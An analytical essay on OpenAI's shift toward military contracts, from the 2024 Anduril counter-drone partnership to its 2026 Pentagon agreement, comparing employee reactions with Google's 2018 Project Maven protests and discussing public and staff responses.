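OpenAI's charter also promises not to help concentrate power unduly, and OpenAI admits in the July principles that putting powerful AI in any government's hands risks doing that. Its remedy is outside oversight. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes an initiative, announced in August, to help oversight bodies gain the expertise and tools to supervise government use of AI. OpenAI also supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These measures fit the charter well, but the military can adopt the models faster than legislators and auditors can learn to supervise them, and OpenAI did not delay its sales until the oversight was in place.

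Some employees answered more directly in December 2024, pointing out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies, The Decoder reported. If they meant only that American policy is inconsistent, the argument still holds, since an imperfect democracy may be worth defending. Their objection is stronger if it concerns where the technology goes. If OpenAI helped improve a counter-drone system and Anduril then sold it to a monarchy that jails its critics, the sale might protect people from attack and help the United States against a more dangerous rival. It would still be hard to describe as support for a democracy.

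In July 2026, OpenAI partly conceded the point, acknowledging that a "democracy-based framework" does not neatly describe every important US ally or partner. A shared strategic interest can count in such a government's favour, but it "should not decide the question by itself". OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, individual and human rights, oversight, the strength of the legal framework and the risks of the particular deployment. If a partner's conduct remains inconsistent with the principles, the company may narrow, suspend or end the work.

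This position is more careful than the one executives reportedly took in 2024, when they stressed the importance of supplying democratically elected governments. It also defends the mission less well, because a government can now qualify without being democratic. OpenAI names no country it would refuse and sets no minimum standard. The principles cover its own partners and uses but include no specific rule for a contractor that sells a finished system abroad. OpenAI's commercial contacts already extended beyond democracies. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* noted that Altman had joined President Trump in Saudi Arabia for the announcement of multibillion-dollar technology deals. That visit is not evidence of military work for the kingdom.

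### What AI safety writers said

Khlaaf's objections, like those of Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, belong to a tradition often called AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as error, bias and unaccountable power. Myers West told The Intercept in 2023 that OpenAI's silence showed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves". AI safety writers worry more about losing control of very capable systems. They seem to have published little sustained commentary on the Anduril deal in December 2024, and former members of OpenAI's policy staff do not appear to have campaigned publicly about it. Shoker's essay came more than a year later and is mainly about transparency.

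OpenAI's charter offered grounds for a safety objection to the deal. In it, OpenAI wrote that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The Anduril announcement instead cited an accelerating race with China as a reason to act. Someone who fears that rivalry will push countries to deploy AI before they can control it could object even if every interceptor worked perfectly and no civilian was hurt. However, a drone-defense project by itself would add little to that danger, which may help explain the muted response.

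Some people in AI safety don't regard weapons as the central problem. Albergotti recalls that Nate Soares, who cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told him on a panel that a superintelligent AI would not need conventional weapons to wipe out humanity. If Soares is right, keeping language models out of drones does little to reduce the largest risk, though the weapons could still be dangerous.

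By 2026 the commentary was more extensive, but it addressed a different subject. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz examined the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and called the demand for "all lawful use" "highly unusual language". Google and xAI had already accepted such a clause, so it was becoming less unusual among AI suppliers. His criticism concerned contract terms that did not exist in 2024, so it is little evidence of how he judged the Anduril project.

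### The case for the change

Defenders of OpenAI can say that the original ban was too broad. As written, it excluded cyber defense and translation along with bombing, and OpenAI's mission gives no obvious reason to deny a soldier help with paperwork. In their view, OpenAI corrected a bad policy, and critics confuse that policy with the mission itself. This argument defends the January 2024 change well, but it works less well for the whole course of events, because OpenAI kept loosening its limits. It replaced a ban on military use with a ban on weapons, and by July 2026 it was prepared to consider support for targeting. The mission now excludes far fewer uses than it once did, though it still rules out some, including mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgment.

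Albergotti offers a different defense, that AI is a tool rather than a weapon, and is so general that no contract could ensure nobody misused it. He expects the military to decide how to use it, since the military will answer for the results. Khlaaf, from the opposite side, is also uneasy about companies making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", as she told Biddle in 2026. Neither point settles what OpenAI should sell. A supplier can leave military decisions to the government and still decline to take part, and if contracts can't prevent misuse, OpenAI has a reason to be more selective about its customers.

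Competition also influenced opinion inside the company. Albergotti cites a person familiar with the discussions who said some employees wanted OpenAI on GenAI.mil to keep xAI's Grok chatbot from gaining an advantage. After the classified agreement, an employee told a reporter, in a story carried by KQ2, that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government against China but thought the company had rushed the contract. Other developers had also moved toward military work before the Anduril deal. GZERO Media noted that Meta had lifted its own military prohibition on 4 November 2024, three days before Anthropic announced its arrangement with Palantir and Amazon. OpenAI's change was therefore part of an industry-wide shift, which makes a purely internal explanation less likely. That shift does not settle whether military work fits OpenAI's mission, because its founders had set it up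 to behave differently from its competitors when competition conflicted with the public good.

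## The comparison with Google's Project Maven protests

Soon after OpenAI announced the Anduril deal, Defense One called it evidence of a "sea change" in Silicon Valley, where Google had given up a Pentagon contract a few years earlier under pressure from employees and users. Calcalist's *AI drives defense innovation with OpenAI and Anduril leading the way* drew the same contrast. The contrast assumes that the work was similar and that the staff had become more willing to do it.

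### What happened at Google

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron report in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the project began by using machine learning to detect vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. It could also track people as they moved to and from different places. Google joined that September. The company said it supplied TensorFlow APIs, which give programmers access to its open-source machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. It said the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

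Some doubts remained about that description. The digital-rights group EFF noted that a letter from Google's staff implied the company had also lent the Pentagon expertise and engineers. Conger and Cameron wrote that the military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017, so the footage came from an ongoing war.

Many employees learned of the contract only in late February 2018, when news of it spread on an internal mailing list. Some were outraged, while others thought the project raised questions worth debating. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured them the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". Employees responded in an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which IT-Online (2018) reprinted. They wrote that Greene had excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once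 the military had the technology, it could easily use it for other applications. OpenAI's staff raised almost the same concern about the Anduril deal six years later.

The letter demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

The published counts of signers differ because the number kept growing. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives 3,000 for April. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in May, along with about a dozen resignations, and Firstpost reported more than 4,600 signers and at least 13 resignations by early June. Some who resigned thought Google should do no military work at all, or that people rather than algorithms should handle work that could kill. Others complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing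 to listen.

On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). This was less than the letter had asked for. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), Greene wrote that the company "honors its contracts" and would not seek follow-on work.

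The staff also got part of the policy they wanted. On 7 June, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for anything else meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". But it said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft later took over the drone work. The protest therefore changed Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's.

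On 4 February 2025, two months after the Anduril announcement, Google removed its pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) found that the old wording was still online on 30 January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and the senior executive James Manyika defended the new principles by citing a "global competition" for AI leadership (Fortune, 2025). The privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

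### The two cases side by side

| | Google and Maven, 2018 | OpenAI and Anduril, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detecting objects in drone footage | Helping operators assess hostile drones |
| Company's description | "Non-offensive uses only" | Defensive systems only |
| How staff learned of it | Internal mailing list, months after the contract began | Forum posts followed the public announcement; no report of earlier notice |
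| Form of protest | Internal debate, signed letter, resignations | Questions and criticism on an internal forum |
| Reported size | More than 4,600 signers | No count |
| Resignations | At least 13 | None reported |
| Result | Contract lapsed; Google adopted a weapons pledge and dropped it in 2025 | No reported change to the deal |

OpenAI's task was easier to defend because the Anduril project was meant to stop drones in the air, whereas Maven helped the military find vehicles and people on the ground. It might even have been acceptable under Google's 2018 principles, since injuring people is not the main purpose of a system that knocks down drones. But Greene's summary of those principles was stricter. She wrote that Google would not support AI for "weaponized systems", which would presumably include an interceptor with an explosive charge.

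OpenAI seems to have planned a closer involvement than Google admitted to. Under Google's principles, reviewers were supposed to consider whether the company was offering general-purpose tools or custom solutions. By its own account, Google had given the Pentagon open-source software that the military could have used without its help. OpenAI agreed to train its models on Anduril's data. OpenAI's withdrawal would probably have harmed its project more than Google's, so OpenAI's staff would have had a stronger position if they had demanded that the company withdraw.

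Google employees asked questions about Project Maven, signed demands about it, and in some cases resigned. OpenAI employees are known only to have questioned and criticised the Anduril deal internally. "Protest" is a loose word for these actions. An employee who asks a difficult question on an internal forum may want only an answer. Signing a demand commits the employee to seeking a particular outcome and lets others count the supporters, while resigning deprives the company of the employee's skills.

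Google's protest also began with arguments on an internal mailing list, and the signed letter came more than a month later. By that standard, the posts OpenAI's employees wrote in the first hours were not unusually mild. The main difference is that no letter or resignation is known to have followed them.

### Explanations for the milder response

Belfield argues in his paper that AI workers had won concessions partly because they had bargaining power, meaning they could harm an employer that refused to agree with them. Their skills were scarce, and companies such as Google depended on the goodwill of ordinary users. Their weaknesses were low union membership and non-disclosure agreements, which discouraged them from speaking publicly even after they left. He warned that their power might decline if universities trained many more specialists, or if a larger workforce no longer shared the same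 values.

On this account, OpenAI's staff should have been in a fairly strong position, since they had rare skills and worked for a company whose best-known product was a consumer chatbot. It seems more likely that too few of them wanted to fight this deal, or that nobody organised those who did. The evidence for the several explanations suggested is uneven.

The war in Ukraine had shown how dangerous cheap drones could be and may have made defense work look more respectable. However, The Decoder's summary of the forum messages does not mention Ukraine, and no employee is on record as saying the war changed their mind.

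There is a little more evidence about China, since the companies' announcement and the executives' reply to staff both cited rivalry with authoritarian states. The employee's 2026 remark that colleagues supported competing with China shows that the argument had some appeal inside OpenAI, but it came fifteen months later and concerned another contract.

Meta and Anthropic had also opened their models to defense users in November 2024. Sherwood News' *OpenAI strikes deal with Anduril to bring its AI to the battlefield* described AI companies as "tripping over each other" to announce military work. Such competition could have weakened the threat to resign, because an employee who left OpenAI for Anthropic would have joined another military supplier. But Google's staff had faced a similar argument in 2018, and their letter replied that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon did not make Maven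 "any less risky for Google".

None of these three explanations easily accounts for the letter that DeepMind employees signed in 2024, a few months before the Anduril deal. Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*, quoting TIME, reports nearly 200 signers, or about 5 percent of the laboratory's staff. The signers also knew about Ukraine and China, and they still made a collective demand. Something about OpenAI or this particular deal probably restrained OpenAI's employees.

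The project's narrow scope is the best-supported explanation. Somerville and Seetharaman (2024) reported in *OpenAI enters Silicon Valley's hot new biz* that OpenAI's technology would not be used with Anduril's other weapons systems, a limit the companies had left out of their announcement. That partly answered the employees who asked about other military uses, but it did not settle what would happen if the target were a crewed aircraft. Their questions also suggest that scope mattered to them, since people who object to all military work have little reason to ask whether a project will stay defensive, though this is an inference from a few paraphrased messages.

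OpenAI's forum may have helped as well, by giving staff a place to object and executives a place to reply within hours. But such a forum does not necessarily keep a protest small. Google had mailing lists in 2018, and Greene took part in several sessions at which supporters and opponents of Maven debated it. These discussions kept attention on the issue. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, later said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that the company had responded by shutting down many of its internal lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

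OpenAI's employees may also have feared being fired for protesting. In April 2024 Google fired workers who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Fortune (2024) reported that their campaign called the firings illegal. There is no evidence that the firings influenced OpenAI's employees.

### The test in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, much larger than the Anduril partnership, tested whether AI workers had come to accept military contracts in general. It followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful" purposes without explicit limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a term it had previously applied only to foreign companies, and OpenAI announced its agreement hours later.

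Before that, Google and OpenAI employees had begun signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and on killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 40 signers from OpenAI and 160 from Google on the evening of Thursday 26 February. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google for Saturday 28 February.

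Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* says that 96 OpenAI employees signed before the company announced its deal on the Friday, which does not quite fit with the figure of 93 on the Saturday. Gizmodo may have used a later total, or the organisers, who verified signatures, may have removed a few. By 10 March the total for both companies was nearly 900.

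Axios put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000 and that of Google's parent company at nearly 200,000. On those figures, Saturday's signers were at least about 1 percent of OpenAI's staff and about 0.3 percent of Google's, a small minority at both companies.

Most signers signed the letter before OpenAI's contract was public, so it was not a petition against that contract. Altman told staff at a meeting on Friday afternoon that an agreement was emerging, Fortune (2026) reported, and he announced it a few hours later. OpenAI then argued that the contract respected the limits the letter had asked for, and some signers may have believed this.

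Some OpenAI employees openly opposed the company's Pentagon deal or said they were unsure about it. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment, accused the company of "window dressing" after it accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the deal was not "worth it", but said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, asked for independent lawyers to analyse the contract's revised wording. No OpenAI employee had criticised the Anduril project so publicly.

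Caitlin Kalinowski went further and resigned. She wrote that AI "has an important role in national security", so she was not rejecting military work as such. Michigan Public reported that she objected to OpenAI announcing the agreement before it had properly defined the safeguards. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation. She had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, before the company announced the Anduril deal, and although she may have disliked that deal too, she did not resign over it.

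Some staff defended the agreement. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety, said people at Anthropic seemed to have "unrealistic expectations" of what a contract could achieve, since a technology company always depends to some extent on how the Pentagon reads the terms. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that technical safeguards and the involvement of OpenAI's experts gave more protection than usage policies alone. A defender quoted in Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying* thought the contract probably offered stronger guarantees than Anthropic had ever had, but admitted not knowing all the details of Anthropic's contract. In Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, a current employee said many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. Gold also found staff who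 were annoyed that observers treated Anthropic as heroic after it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years.

OpenAI changed the contract within three days. At the weekend Mulligan had said that the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", such as location data from phones. The surveillance terms OpenAI added on Monday 2 March covered such data. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Gold noted that the text Altman posted added nothing on autonomous weapons, one of the open letter's two subjects.

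It is hard to say how much of this the employees achieved. The Information reported that Altman, Mulligan and Barak tried to calm them by explaining the deal in more detail, so management clearly took their concerns seriously. But lawyers, customers and the press were making the same complaints that weekend. A competitor had also just publicly refused similar terms, which made OpenAI's concessions easier to see. OpenAI did not face that embarrassing comparison in December 2024.

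Google's employees had less success that spring. Almost 600 signed a letter against a deal to put Google's Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and a DeepMind researcher said the number had since reached about a thousand. Google went ahead and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for the workers' loss of influence, and said companies now thought AI might replace engineers. Her explanation involves lower demand for engineers, whereas Belfield had expected that a larger supply of specialists might weaken workers' influence.

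The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that AI workers had stopped resisting. They fit the view that OpenAI's staff had tolerated the Anduril deal partly because it was narrow, but they don't prove it, because the later agreement also raised the question of spying on Americans and came during a public dispute. Nor do they show that resistance still worked. OpenAI revised its contract but kept it, and Google did not give way at all, whereas in 2018 Google had let Maven lapse.

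### Public reaction

In 2018, the Google employees had support from outside the company. Academics circulated a letter backing them, which one of its first signatories republished as *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018), and the Tech Workers Coalition ran a petition asking other large technology companies to refuse Pentagon work too.

The public response to the Anduril deal seems to have been mostly commentary in the press. Some of it concerned Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, more than drones. TRT World's *OpenAI's battlefield foray, led by self-described 'radical zionist'* objected to his declared "unqualified support" for Israel and suggested that the collaboration might end in disaster for civilians, but offered no evidence that Anduril would deploy the models there. Calcalist described Luckey as a staunch Trump supporter and noted that Palantir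 co-founder Peter Thiel was a major backer of Anduril through his venture fund. These are reasons to distrust a business partner, and they matter to anyone who shares the employees' unease about Anduril, but they have little bearing on whether shooting down drones is wrong. Neither article mentions a boycott.

By contrast, the 2026 agreement affected how some people used ChatGPT, or at least how they talked about it. Critics started a campaign to persuade users to switch to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and activists covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with chalk messages such as "Where are your redlines?" Kahn reported that Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. The ranking suggests that some users switched, but it measures new downloads, not cancelled accounts, and some may have come from people who had never heard of Claude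 until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic put it in the news.

Nobody appears to have polled the public about the Anduril deal itself, so there is no good measure of how many people outside OpenAI objected to it, or would have if they had known about it.
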